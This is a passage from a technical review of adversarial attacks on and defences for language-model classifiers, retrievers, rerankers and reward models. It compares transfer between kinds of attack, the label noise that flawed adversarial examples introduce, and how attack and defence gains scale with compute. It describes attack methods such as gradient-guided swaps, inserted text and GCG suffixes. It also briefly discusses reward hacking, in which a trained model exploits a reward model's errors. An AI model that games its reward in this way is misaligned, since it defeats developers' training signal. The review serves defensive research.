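FreeLB++ had the best result in three of the four columns, but six other defences, including ordinary FreeLB, beat it under BERT-Attack on news. Input-space training came second to FreeLB++ against TextFooler on news, but tied for last of the eleven on IMDB. IMDB reviews are nearly five times as long as the news texts, which makes a fixed set of examples less useful.

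Embedding-space training doesn't need a list of substitutes, which may be why it transfers fairly well here. With FreeLB on news, raising the perturbation size ε from 0.01 to 1 increased accuracy under TextFooler from 30.5% to 45.8% and barely changed clean accuracy. This fits the earlier calculation that small perturbations don't reach the nearest synonym. Past a certain number of steps, accuracy fell on both clean and attacked text, perhaps because the perturbed vectors no longer resembled the original text.

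Defences that use a synonym list depend heavily on how well it matches the attacker's. Li and colleagues gave the attacker and the defender different lists, since a real attacker would not share theirs. When they let the defender use the attacker's list, accuracy on news under the TextFooler attack rose from 28.2% to 39.0% for the convex-hull method and from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER. In Dong and colleagues' test, where the lists matched, training on the convex hull gave BERT 70% accuracy under attack on IMDB, compared with 19% in Li and colleagues' test. The two tests also used different attacks and limits, so the lists explain only part of that gap.

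Li and colleagues also avoided one source of false robustness in their benchmark by averaging SAFER's scores for the altered copies of a text instead of counting each copy's predicted label as a vote. Counting votes raised SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler from 31.8% to 78.6%. But the copies usually get the same label, so a single substitution rarely changes the count, and the attack gets little information to guide its search. The benchmark did not include the recalibration that Raina and colleagues later recommended, so some of the remaining differences could reflect how confident each classifier was.

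### Edits, swaps and inserted text

All of Li and colleagues' attacks make small changes throughout a text. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, by Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, compares such attacks with ones that insert text. It covers three kinds of model that give texts a score instead of a label. A retriever turns a search query and each passage into vectors and scores how similar they are. A reranker processes the query and a passage together and scores the match more thoroughly. A reward model scores a language model's answers so that further training can favour the better ones.

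Three of the attacks edit a text step by step to raise its score, until an irrelevant passage ranks first or a bad answer outscores a good one.

- **Simple edits** insert, delete or swap characters, and duplicate, delete or swap words.
- **Gradient-guided swaps** use HotFlip to choose replacement tokens, which are the words or word pieces that the model reads.
- **Language-model swaps** replace words with others that fit the context.

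The remaining two attacks insert text. One puts an unrelated sentence, such as an advertisement, into a good passage or answer and succeeds if the score rises at all. The other, used only on retrievers and rerankers, puts the search query into an irrelevant passage and succeeds if the passage ranks first.

The researchers trained separate models on simple edits, gradient-guided swaps and inserted text. For simple edits, swaps and inserted sentences, they added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

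*w* · max(0, *s*(*x*′) − *s*(*x*))²

*s*(*x*) is the score of the original text, *s*(*x*′) is the score of the altered text, and *w* sets the strength of the training. If an edit raises the score from 2.0 to 2.5, the penalty is 0.25*w*, but an edit that lowers the score has no penalty. The researchers altered each training example in only one round, so the training attacks were much weaker than the test attacks. They trained other models on embeddings perturbed with one gradient step, and on paraphrases, with a penalty for any difference between the scores of a text and its paraphrase.

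At each step, the test attacks kept the 16 best altered texts and tried 16 variants of each. They ran for up to 512 steps, so they could score up to 131,072 candidates for a single text. With the 128-step search mentioned earlier, strong training on simple edits seemed to reduce that attack's success rate against the retriever from 72% to 9%. With the full 512-step search, the rate fell only from nearly 100% to 78%.

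Since most attacks eventually succeeded, the researchers counted how many steps each attack needed. They trained each model at three strengths and calculated the rank correlation between strength and robustness. In the table, 1 means stronger training always went with more robustness, 0 means no relationship, and a negative number means stronger training tended to make the model easier to fool. The original figures for inserted text have the opposite sign because they measure the attack's success.

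| Model and test attack | Trained on simple edits | On gradient-guided swaps | On embeddings | On inserted text | On paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retriever** | | | | | |
| Simple edits | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Language-model swaps | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Inserted sentence | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
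| Inserted query | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| **Reranker** | | | | | |
| Simple edits | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.68 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Language-model swaps | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Inserted sentence | −0.32 | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Inserted query | −0.03 | 0.12 | −0.20 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| **Reward model** | | | | | |
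| Simple edits | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Language-model swaps | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Inserted sentence | 0.17 | 0.28 | −0.07 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

The main pattern fits the argument from similarity. Training on edits or swaps protected all three models against other edits and swaps, but neither this nor training on embeddings reliably protected against inserted text. For the reranker, sentence insertions succeeded more often when training on simple edits was stronger.

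Similarity between attacks only partly explains how well protection transfers. Similarity is the same in both directions, yet training the retriever on simple edits helped against gradient-guided swaps (0.87) far more than training on the swaps helped against simple edits (0.37). Simple edits may cover a wider range of changes. Training the reward model on inserted text also protected it against edits and swaps, more than training on embeddings did. In the A2T experiment, training with substitutes from an embedding space usually helped more against PSO, which uses a different source of synonyms, than against TextFooler, which uses a similar one. How thoroughly an attack searches and how loose its constraints are can matter as much as the kind of change it makes.

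A high correlation can also go with a small benefit. The retriever's robustness to gradient-guided swaps rose consistently with the strength of training on simple edits (a correlation of 0.87). But even the strongest training increased the average number of steps the attack needed only from 16 to 24, and the attack still succeeded every time. The next table shows the size of the effect for the reranker at medium strength, using the average number of steps an attack needed (counting a failed attack as 512) and the success rate of inserted sentences.

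| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentences that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% |
| Simple edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% |
| Embeddings | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% |
| Inserted text | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.2% |
| Paraphrases | 114 | 55 | 88 | 21.1% |
| Combined | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.3% |

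Combined training used everything except paraphrases, which had given little protection. It did best overall, although training on a single attack sometimes gave slightly more protection against that attack. It also improved the ranking quality of the retriever and the reranker on ordinary text, but the reward model's accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

Most of this success comes from covering more attacks in training rather than from transfer. Language-model swaps are the only test attack that none of the combined methods used. Against them, the reranker's average rose from 88 steps to 116, but the success rate fell only from 93.8% to 92.4%. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) also found that combining attacks works best, in this case for classifiers that judge the sentiment of Bangla text. Training on all their attacks made each attack less successful than training on only paraphrases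 or only back-translations did. Their result has the same limitation, because the combined training included every attack in the test.

### An attacker that nobody designed

Reward models face another kind of attack when developers use them to train a language model. The language model learns to write answers that score highly, and it may do this by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of writing better answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. These answers are fluent text written from scratch, so they differ from all the edits, swaps and insertions used in adversarial training.

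Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an ordinary reward model and, separately, with one that had received combined adversarial training. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared the answers. With a weak penalty for drifting from the original model, Gemini judged the answers from training with the adversarially trained reward model better in 46.3% of comparisons and those from training with the ordinary one better in 42.6%, with the rest tied. With the penalty doubled, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. Llama also tended to drift less when trained with the adversarially trained reward model.

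These differences are small but statistically significant, and they are some of the better evidence that protection can transfer to an unfamiliar attack. The judge rated the overall quality of the answers, so the differences don't directly show that reward hacking decreased. Better accuracy on ordinary text probably doesn't fully explain them, though. A reward model with stronger adversarial training had a slightly higher loss on ordinary data than the undefended one, but the judge still preferred the answers of the language model trained with it.

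### From scores to labels

A classifier also computes a score for each label, and an attack raises the score of a wrong label. The main lesson should therefore carry over, so developers should not expect training on word swaps to protect a classifier against inserted sentences. Jia and Liang's system is a more extreme case, because its protection failed when the attack changed only the inserted sentence's position and the people it named.

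The success rates of these attacks do not carry over to classifiers, because the attacks did not need to preserve the meaning of the passages they edited. In one example, an attack made 407 edits to a passage about trees and turned half of it into gibberish, but the passage was still irrelevant to a question about caffeine. Hundreds of edits to a film review could easily leave it with no correct label, and the constraints that prevent this also make an attack on a classifier less likely to succeed. Inserted text has a similar problem, because a sentence of praise added to a negative review may change the label that a reader would choose, whereas an unrelated advertisement does not make a good answer better.

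### A defence that trains on no attack

If a defence needs no adversarial examples, it can't become too specialised in the attack that produced them. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, propose such a method, called PURE. It changes the vectors in BERT's last layer, where each token in the text has one. In each text, PURE finds the main direction that these vectors share, called the first principal component, and removes it from every vector:

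*x* − (*x* · *v*) *v*

Here *x* is a token's vector and *v* is a vector of length 1 in the main direction. If *x* = (3, 1) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), then *x* · *v* = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6*v* = (1.56, 2.08) from *x* leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has no component in the direction of *v*. The vectors of very common words tend to point close to this direction, and Wang and colleagues suggest that attackers can exploit it. PURE then combines the resulting vectors using an attention layer with no weights of its own, and developers train the classifier on ordinary text as usual.

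The table compares it with embedding-space training on SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews. PGD, the multi-step method that Mądry and colleagues used for images, is applied here to embeddings.

| Training of BERT | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 6.3% | 30.4% | 13.8% |
| PGD | 91.2% | 12.6% | 36.6% | 22.3% |
| FreeLB | 92.2% | 10.8% | 36.6% | 20.9% |
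| PURE | 90.9% | 30.4% | 47.2% | 36.0% |

PURE improved accuracy by 17 to 24 points under all three attacks and beat the nine other defences in the comparison on this dataset. It took 1.2 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 2.6 times for FreeLB. It also did better than input-space training with up to four adversarial examples per original text. The gains from input-space training levelled off as more examples were added. The comparison leaves out FreeLB++, the strongest defence in Li and colleagues' benchmark. It also covers only attacks that change words or characters, not those that insert text.

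The method is less effective on Qwen2.5, a newer language model that generates text. Removing one component raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.7% to 9.1% but did not help against the other two attacks. Removing three raised accuracy under TextFooler to 13.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.5% to 91.2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that several directions matter in such models, whereas BERT has one dominant direction.

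Even for BERT, most of the improvement appears only when removing the component is combined with the attention layer. Removing the component alone raised accuracy under TextFooler only to 10.3%, while the attention layer alone raised it to 16.1%.

Randomness also contributes. PURE estimates the main direction with a fast method that uses random numbers. When Wang and colleagues calculated it exactly, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 30.4% to 24.5% on SST2. On MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs, it fell from 17.2% to 3.9%, close to the 2.3% of an undefended classifier. Wang and colleagues suggest that the randomness makes the classifier's output harder for an attacker to predict. If so, it may disrupt the attack's search without removing the adversarial examples, much as extreme confidence does. An adaptive attack could average the output over many runs to cancel the randomness, but Wang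 and colleagues tested only standard attacks with default settings.

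## What happens when the generated examples are flawed?

A substitution can change the correct label of a text, but adversarial training keeps the old one. Morris and colleagues examined a film review in which three people "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler turned this into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative. The new prediction was correct because the sentence was no longer praise, but a developer who trained on it would still label it positive.

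Replacing a word with a near neighbour in embedding space, or with a language model's fluent guess, can reverse a review's sentiment. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, includes a review in which an attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic".

### Wrong labels as noise

"Label noise" is the machine learning term for wrong labels in training data. Suppose the classifier gives the "baffling" sentence a 90% probability of being negative. If the sentence is wrongly labelled "positive", the loss is −ln 0.1 = 2.3, and training pushes up the score for "positive" with a strength of 0.9. At a probability of 50%, the strength would have been only 0.5. Flawed examples therefore do the most damage when the classifier was most confident in the right answer.

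The original sentence is usually in the training data too, also labelled "positive". The easiest way for the classifier to fit both sentences is to ignore the words that differ, which are the words a reader would use to tell praise from criticism. Suppose the data contain 40 similar texts with the word "baffling", of which 30 are correctly labelled negative reviews and 10 are flawed examples labelled "positive". If the classifier can't tell the two groups apart, it minimises its loss by giving "positive" a probability of 25%, when the right probability is close to zero.

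An attack's search also favours flawed examples. Suppose 10% of the permitted substitutions reverse the correct label, and the classifier changes its prediction for 80% of those but only 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 substitutions, 80 that reverse the label and 45 that don't would then count as successes, so 64% of the "adversarial examples" would have the wrong label. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) reports signs of this in Yelp reviews. Of the words that the PWWS attack removed, 75% were relatively more common in reviews with the correct label, compared with 34% of the words it inserted.

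Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that inherited labels help explain robust overfitting, where a model becomes less resistant to attacks on new inputs late in training. In a simple image experiment, *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) found that the more wrong labels a network memorised, the easier it was to fool. But *NoiLIn* (2021) reduced robust overfitting in image models by adding wrong labels, sometimes to 40% of the data or more. Noise spread over unrelated images may discourage memorisation without teaching the model a particular pattern. Flawed substitutions are more systematic, since they repeatedly pair words of one class with the label of another.

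The best evidence that a text classifier can learn to ignore important words comes from Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*. They attacked classifiers with synonyms, which should leave the prediction unchanged, and with antonyms, which should change it. One antonym attack replaced "difference" with "sameness" in "What's the difference between analog and digital system?", and BERT still classified the result as a duplicate of a question about their difference. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. An antonym attack succeeds if the prediction stays the same.

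| Training of BERT | Clean accuracy | Synonym attack | Antonym attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER, which trains on random synonym substitutions, gave the most protection against synonym attacks but made BERT more vulnerable to antonym substitutions. With RoBERTa, the antonym attack's success rate rose even more, from 55.9% to 67.2%. A2T had almost no such effect, perhaps because it changes at most 10% of the words and has stricter constraints. The experiment can't show whether SAFER had this effect because its lists contained wrong synonyms or because training on good synonyms also made BERT less sensitive to other changes. Some antonym substitutions also leave the correct label unchanged, so the true error rates are probably lower than those in the table.

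The balanced method trains on both kinds of substitution. It moves a text's vector closer to the vector of its synonym version and further from the vector of its antonym version. This greatly reduced the antonym attack's success, but gave less protection against synonyms than SAFER or A2T did.

Clean accuracy barely differs between the four classifiers, so it would not have revealed the problem. Attack success rate can even hide it. If 20 of 100 attacked texts now have a different correct label, a classifier that labels all 100 correctly has an attack success rate of 20%. A classifier that ignores the changes and gets those 20 wrong has a rate of 0%, so it looks better.

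The problem also affects image classifiers and certified defences. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to images that altered the correct class according to human judges. The changes were within the range where some classifiers provably kept their original label, so those classifiers were guaranteed to mislabel the changed images.

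### How often do examples keep their meaning?

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TextFooler, reports few problems with the attack's examples. Human judges gave the altered text the same label as the original for 92% of film-review sentences and 85% of sentence pairs.

Morris and colleagues used a stricter test. They showed judges the original and altered texts with the differences highlighted, and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Examples from TextFooler averaged 3.28, and examples from the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). Judges tend to give higher scores when asked only whether two texts are "similar", because the texts share most of their words.

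Hauser and colleagues had people judge single substitutions, shown with a few words of context, on a seven-point scale. The table's first column shows the share of substitutions with an average score above 5, or "somewhat agree". The other columns come from *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), which surveyed 378 people about attacked reviews of up to 50 words. CLARE, like BAE and BERT-Attack, takes its substitutes from a language model.

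| Attack | Substitutions that keep the meaning | Texts that readers label correctly | Texts with new grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% | 50.5% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% | 48.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% | 55.4% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% | 29.0% |
| CLARE | – | 55.4% | 16.4% |

Across the nine attacks in their survey, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers gave 71.9% of the altered texts the original label, compared with 88.8% of unaltered reviews. If readers were equally reliable on both, about 22% of the altered texts would have a reversed label. The same calculation gives 4% for TextFooler and 43% for BAE and CLARE. *TCAB* found a similar overall result, with 67.6% of labels preserved, for a wider range of attacks and for abusive comments as well as reviews.

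Hauser and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion, that 96% to 99% of the adversarial examples from four attacks are invalid. They estimated this figure rather than having people judge whole examples. They assumed that an example is valid only if every substitution in it is, and that substitutions are independent. With 24% of TextFooler's substitutions valid, an example with three substitutions would be valid only 0.24³ = 1.4% of the time. This may be a fair estimate of how many examples keep their exact meaning, but it is weak evidence about how many keep their label. "A decent lunch" and "a superb dinner" mean different things, yet both are positive. The survey of labels is therefore the better guide for adversarial training.

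*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examines why the substitutions are so poor. PWWS takes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary but ignores which sense of a word the text uses. For example, it could replace "recommend" in "I highly recommend it" with "urge", which is a synonym only when "recommend" means "push for something". PWWS replaced 26,600 words in news items, 20.2% of them with a synonym for the right sense and 75.4% with a synonym for the wrong sense.

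The other methods suggested even fewer WordNet synonyms. Among 30 candidates for a word, the adjusted embeddings that TextFooler uses supplied an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, and BERT, when filling a gap, supplied 0.08. BERT also occasionally suggested an antonym, while the adjusted embeddings suggested none. WordNet is a strict standard, since two words can be interchangeable in a sentence without sharing an entry. The absence of antonyms fits with TextFooler's good record of preserving labels.

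### Can a language model check the examples?

Asking people to check every training example is expensive, so developers increasingly use language models instead. How well this works depends heavily on the model. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Llama-3-70B both rewrote spam messages and scored how similar the rewrites were to the originals. The researchers found that many rewrites received high scores despite keeping only fragments of the message. A fragment that no longer advertises anything isn't spam, so training on it as spam would add label noise. The researchers recommend using GPT-4o as the checker instead.

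*LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o to assess word-substitution attacks on short film reviews. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original reviews correctly. Five attacks scored between 61% and 66% on a measure meant to detect attacks that work by changing the meaning, where higher is better. These figures are hard to interpret because GPT-4o is itself vulnerable to adversarial text. If it labels an altered review differently, the correct label may have changed, or the attack may have fooled GPT-4o too. A vote among several models, such as the one used to build the Chinese safety filter CHILLGuard, helps only if the models make different mistakes.

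Labels can also be wrong without any change in meaning. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) found that 10,847 of 32,574 records in one training set for detectors of machine-written text had the wrong label, because the developers had put machine-written texts in place of human ones when assembling the data. A simple comparison with the source texts exposed the error, whereas detecting a change in meaning requires someone to read the text.

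### What stricter constraints do to an attack

Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's constraints until judges agreed, on average, that the examples preserved the original meaning. They raised the minimum similarity between the old and new word from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between the sentences, and added a grammar checker. The table shows the effect on attacks against BERT.

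| Dataset | Meaning score before | Meaning score after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The similarity limit for words had the largest effect. Removing this limit raised the attack's success rate on Rotten Tomatoes from 10.6% to 52.9%, whereas removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%. TextFooler's success therefore depends much more on loose synonyms than on bad grammar.

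Part of TextFooler's success also came from a flaw in how it checked sentences. Hauser and colleagues noticed that after each substitution, it compared the new text with the previous version instead of the original, so small changes could add up to a large one. When they compared every version with the original and kept the same thresholds, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

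Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is much more robust than research on attacks suggests. The evidence supports this for synonym substitution, but a lower success rate doesn't prove that the missing examples were all invalid, because strict thresholds also exclude good substitutions. Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted many word pairs that Morris and colleagues' limits would reject.

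Stricter constraints leave fewer examples for training. From the 9,595 training sentences in Rotten Tomatoes, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and the strict version produced 825. Morris and colleagues added each set to the original data and trained BERT five times on each. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered clean accuracy and the strict ones slightly raised it, but neither made a significant difference to robustness. Because one set was nine times as large, the comparison can't separate the effect of the examples' quality from the effect of their number. The results also varied a lot between training runs, so Morris and colleagues suggest that the improvement Jin and colleagues reported may have come from a single lucky run.

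### Bad grammar and wrong labels

Researchers often call adversarial examples "low-quality" without saying whether the text is badly written or has the wrong label. TextFooler changed "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick", which is ungrammatical but still negative, so a classifier trained to label it negative is learning from a correct label. "The acting was good" is grammatical, but if it was generated from "The acting was bad" and keeps that sentence's negative label, it teaches the classifier that "good" is negative.

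In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, grammar errors and changed labels often occurred in different attacks. CLARE added the fewest grammar errors but tied for worst at preserving labels. TextFooler added grammar errors to half of its texts but preserved most labels. A filter for fluency would therefore favour CLARE's examples, which are more harmful for training because more of them have the wrong label.

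Training on odd text can help. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) trained BERT-type classifiers on sentences in which one word had been replaced, either at random or using the gradient, without requiring the result to make sense. This reduced the success of their own single-word attack by 30.4% and 21.2% on two classifiers, and also weakened attacks that change several words. Replacing one word often leaves enough of the sentence intact to preserve its label, although a word chosen using the gradient may change it.

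Hauser and colleagues went further and replaced up to 40% of the words in each text, choosing the most important ones. They picked substitutes at random from a loose list of similar words, favouring the less similar ones. The table compares this method with two kinds of adversarial training.

| Training of BERT | News, clean accuracy | News, TextFooler succeeds | Yelp, clean accuracy | Yelp, TextFooler succeeds |
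|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 85.0% | 97.3% | 90.5% |
| Random substitutions | 94.8% | 52.4% | 97.1% | 29.8% |
| TextFooler examples, made once | 94.3% | 56.2% | 96.7% | 95.1% |
| Adversarial examples, made during training | 92.8% | 34.5% | 95.9% | 59.5% |

Random substitutions worked best on Yelp and took far less time than either kind of adversarial training. Hauser and colleagues stopped the last method early on Yelp to save computation, so it might have caught up. They did not test the classifiers on antonyms, so some of the lower success rates may come from classifiers that now ignore real changes in sentiment, as SAFER's did.

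*Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) gives the most direct comparison of different sources of examples. Xu and colleagues trained a neural network to rewrite Yelp reviews so that they fool a sentiment classifier. They call the attack "grey-box" because it needs access to the classifier only during training. The first versions of the attack often destroyed the reviews' sentiment. For one version, two annotators agreed that the sentiment was preserved in only 12% of the examples.

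Two changes raised this to 64%. The first lowered the generator's target from making the classifier 100% sure of the wrong label to making it about 60% sure, which was easier to reach without completely reversing the sentiment. The second was to use embeddings that keep antonyms apart. Xu and colleagues then trained a classifier and the generator together, and compared that classifier with ones trained on examples from HotFlip and TextFooler. The table shows accuracy on unaltered reviews and under four attacks. TYC is an older attack that replaces words with neighbours in embedding space.

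| Training | Unaltered reviews | Under TYC | Under HotFlip | Under TextFooler | Under the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8% | 75.3% | 75.3% | 73.6% | 74.0% |
| On HotFlip's examples | 96.6% | 69.5% | 61.2% | 66.4% | 83.2% |
| On TextFooler's examples | 96.9% | 73.1% | 80.1% | 74.5% | 86.3% |
| With the generator | 97.2% | 76.0% | 97.1% | 76.5% | 90.0% |

Training on HotFlip's examples made the classifier easier to fool with three of the four attacks, including HotFlip itself. Xu and colleagues suspect that the examples were too poor in quality and added noise, but they did not test this, for example by removing the worst ones. It's also unclear which fault in the examples would be to blame. In one case, HotFlip replaced "hard" with "ginko" in a complaint about a company that was "hard to deal with", which made the phrase nonsensical but left the review negative.

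The human ratings suggest that keeping the right label matters more than sounding natural. Judges found TextFooler's texts the most natural, but the generator's texts preserved the sentiment best, and the classifier trained with the generator was the most robust. However, that classifier saw examples that changed throughout training, while the others had one fixed example per review, and this could explain much of the difference in robustness.

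### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

In principle, a classifier need not lose clean accuracy to gain robustness, although researchers often describe such a trade-off, and *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) calls it "an apparent conflict". If no permitted alteration changes the correct label, a classifier that labels every text correctly also labels every altered text correctly, so it has perfect clean accuracy and an attack success rate of zero.

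If some permitted alterations do change the label, adversarial training teaches the classifier to ignore differences it needs for accurate classification. For example, a classifier that ignores the difference between "riveting" and "baffling" can't use it to understand reviews. Accuracy should fall more when the constraints are looser, and it did for the A2T variant that took substitutes from a masked language model.

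Accuracy can also fall when every label is right, because real classifiers rely on weak hints. Suppose 60% of positive reviews use "film" and 60% of negative ones use "movie". On reviews that are otherwise too hard to classify, guessing from this word would be right 60% of the time. An attacker can swap the two words without changing the label, so adversarial training teaches the classifier to ignore them, and its guesses on these reviews are then right only half the time. If a tenth of reviews are this hard, clean accuracy falls by one percentage point.

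Training on adversarial examples can also raise accuracy, since they add training data and make the classifier less likely to memorise particular words. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) tested two kinds of network on three datasets. Accuracy on adversarial examples rose in all six cases, and clean accuracy rose in five. On Yelp, an LSTM's clean accuracy rose from 96.4% to 97.3% and its accuracy on adversarial examples from 30.0% to 46.7%. Human judges had labelled the altered texts about as accurately as the originals, so there was probably little label noise.

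This disproves the claim that robustness always reduces accuracy, but it doesn't show that robustness never does. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), clean accuracy on IMDB fell gradually as adversarial training continued. In Hauser and colleagues' news experiment, the method that gave the most protection also lost the most accuracy, 1.7 points. Certified training can reduce accuracy far more, and the certified network for IMDB reviews lost eight points.

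The kind of adversarial training matters too. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) compared several methods on sentiment classification. Training on altered text, or on extra text added beforehand, made the classifiers more robust, while perturbing the embeddings improved accuracy on unaltered text more. They also discuss an earlier study in which adding adversarial examples reduced errors on ordinary text, and attribute this to the larger training set. If they are right, a developer could get the same improvement by adding ordinary text, without running an attack, which can introduce wrong labels.

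## Who gains when attacker and defender both spend more compute?

Most of the experiments so far tested a classifier of one size against an attack with a fixed budget. But attackers can search for longer, and developers can train for longer or choose a larger model. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measures how much each side gains from more compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed.

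### Models, tasks and attacks

Howe and colleagues turned language models into classifiers by replacing the last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that scores two labels. Most of their results come from Pythia, a family of ten models trained on the same text. The Pythia classifiers have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. They also used Qwen2.5, a newer and more capable family that comes in fewer sizes. They first trained each classifier for three epochs on 20,000 ordinary examples.

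Two of the six tasks were detecting spam emails and judging IMDB reviews. In two more, the classifier compared a pair of conversations and picked the one with the more helpful AI assistant in one task and the more harmless in the other. The last two were artificial tasks, deciding whether two passwords match and which of two words is longer. No Pythia model reached 75% accuracy on the two conversation tasks, but even the smallest model did well on the other four.

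All three attacks add a short string of tokens, usually gibberish, to the end of the unchanged text. The weakest attack tries random tokens. BEAST builds the string one token at a time and keeps the most promising versions. GCG, the strongest, uses the gradient to decide which tokens to change. Gibberish at the end of an email rarely changes whether the email is spam, and in the artificial tasks the classifier's instructions are to ignore anything after the input. The original label therefore stays correct far more often than it does with word substitution.

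### Size alone is an unreliable defence

Before adversarial training, larger models were sometimes harder to fool. The GCG attack succeeded on nearly every IMDB review against the smallest Pythia model, but on fewer than 20% against the largest. But on the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and size made no difference on the word-length task.

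*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a similarly irregular pattern in seven generative language models. Attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time against a 7-billion-parameter model and 30.8% of the time against a 3-billion-parameter model from another family. Attacks tended to succeed less often against larger models (rank correlation −0.64), but with only seven models this could be chance.

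More attack compute helped much more consistently. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ is the attack compute, Howe and colleagues fitted their results with

ρ / (1 − ρ) = *c* · κ^*a*

The left side is the odds of success. Suppose *a* = 1 and the attack succeeds on 10% of texts, which gives odds of 1 to 9. Doubling the compute doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or a success rate of about 18%. Larger models often had a smaller *a*, so extra compute helped the attacker less, though not on every task.

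### Training in rounds

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds, each with three steps.

1. Attack 200 training examples using the current classifier, and add the results to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and the clean data. In the first round, 200 of these are attacked examples. From the fourth round on, 800 are, with a preference for recent examples and ones with a high loss.
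3. Train on the 1,000 examples and save a copy of the classifier.

The attack used in training also grew stronger, from 8 search steps at the start to 64 at the end, because a classifier soon learns to resist a weak search.

Nearly all the compute goes into that search. Each GCG step tests more than a hundred candidate texts, so 64 steps take over 8,000 runs of the classifier, and attacking 200 examples takes about 1.7 million. Training on 1,000 examples uses about as much compute as 3,000 runs. Reusing calculations for the unchanged part of the text reduces the compute needed for the search, but the difference is still large. To spend similar amounts of compute on each model size, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest Pythia model 60 rounds and the largest only five.

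On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean text stayed the same or improved, even though attacked examples eventually made up four fifths of the training data. The question-answering model described earlier could tolerate only a much smaller share, perhaps because its attacked examples were fixed, while the pool here kept growing. The attacks here also used meaningless strings, which are easier for a model to ignore than plausible sentences.

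Larger models needed fewer examples but more compute to reach a given level of robustness, because each search step and update takes more compute in a larger network. Models that were more robust at the start stayed ahead during training, but the gap did not widen.

### How far the protection carried over

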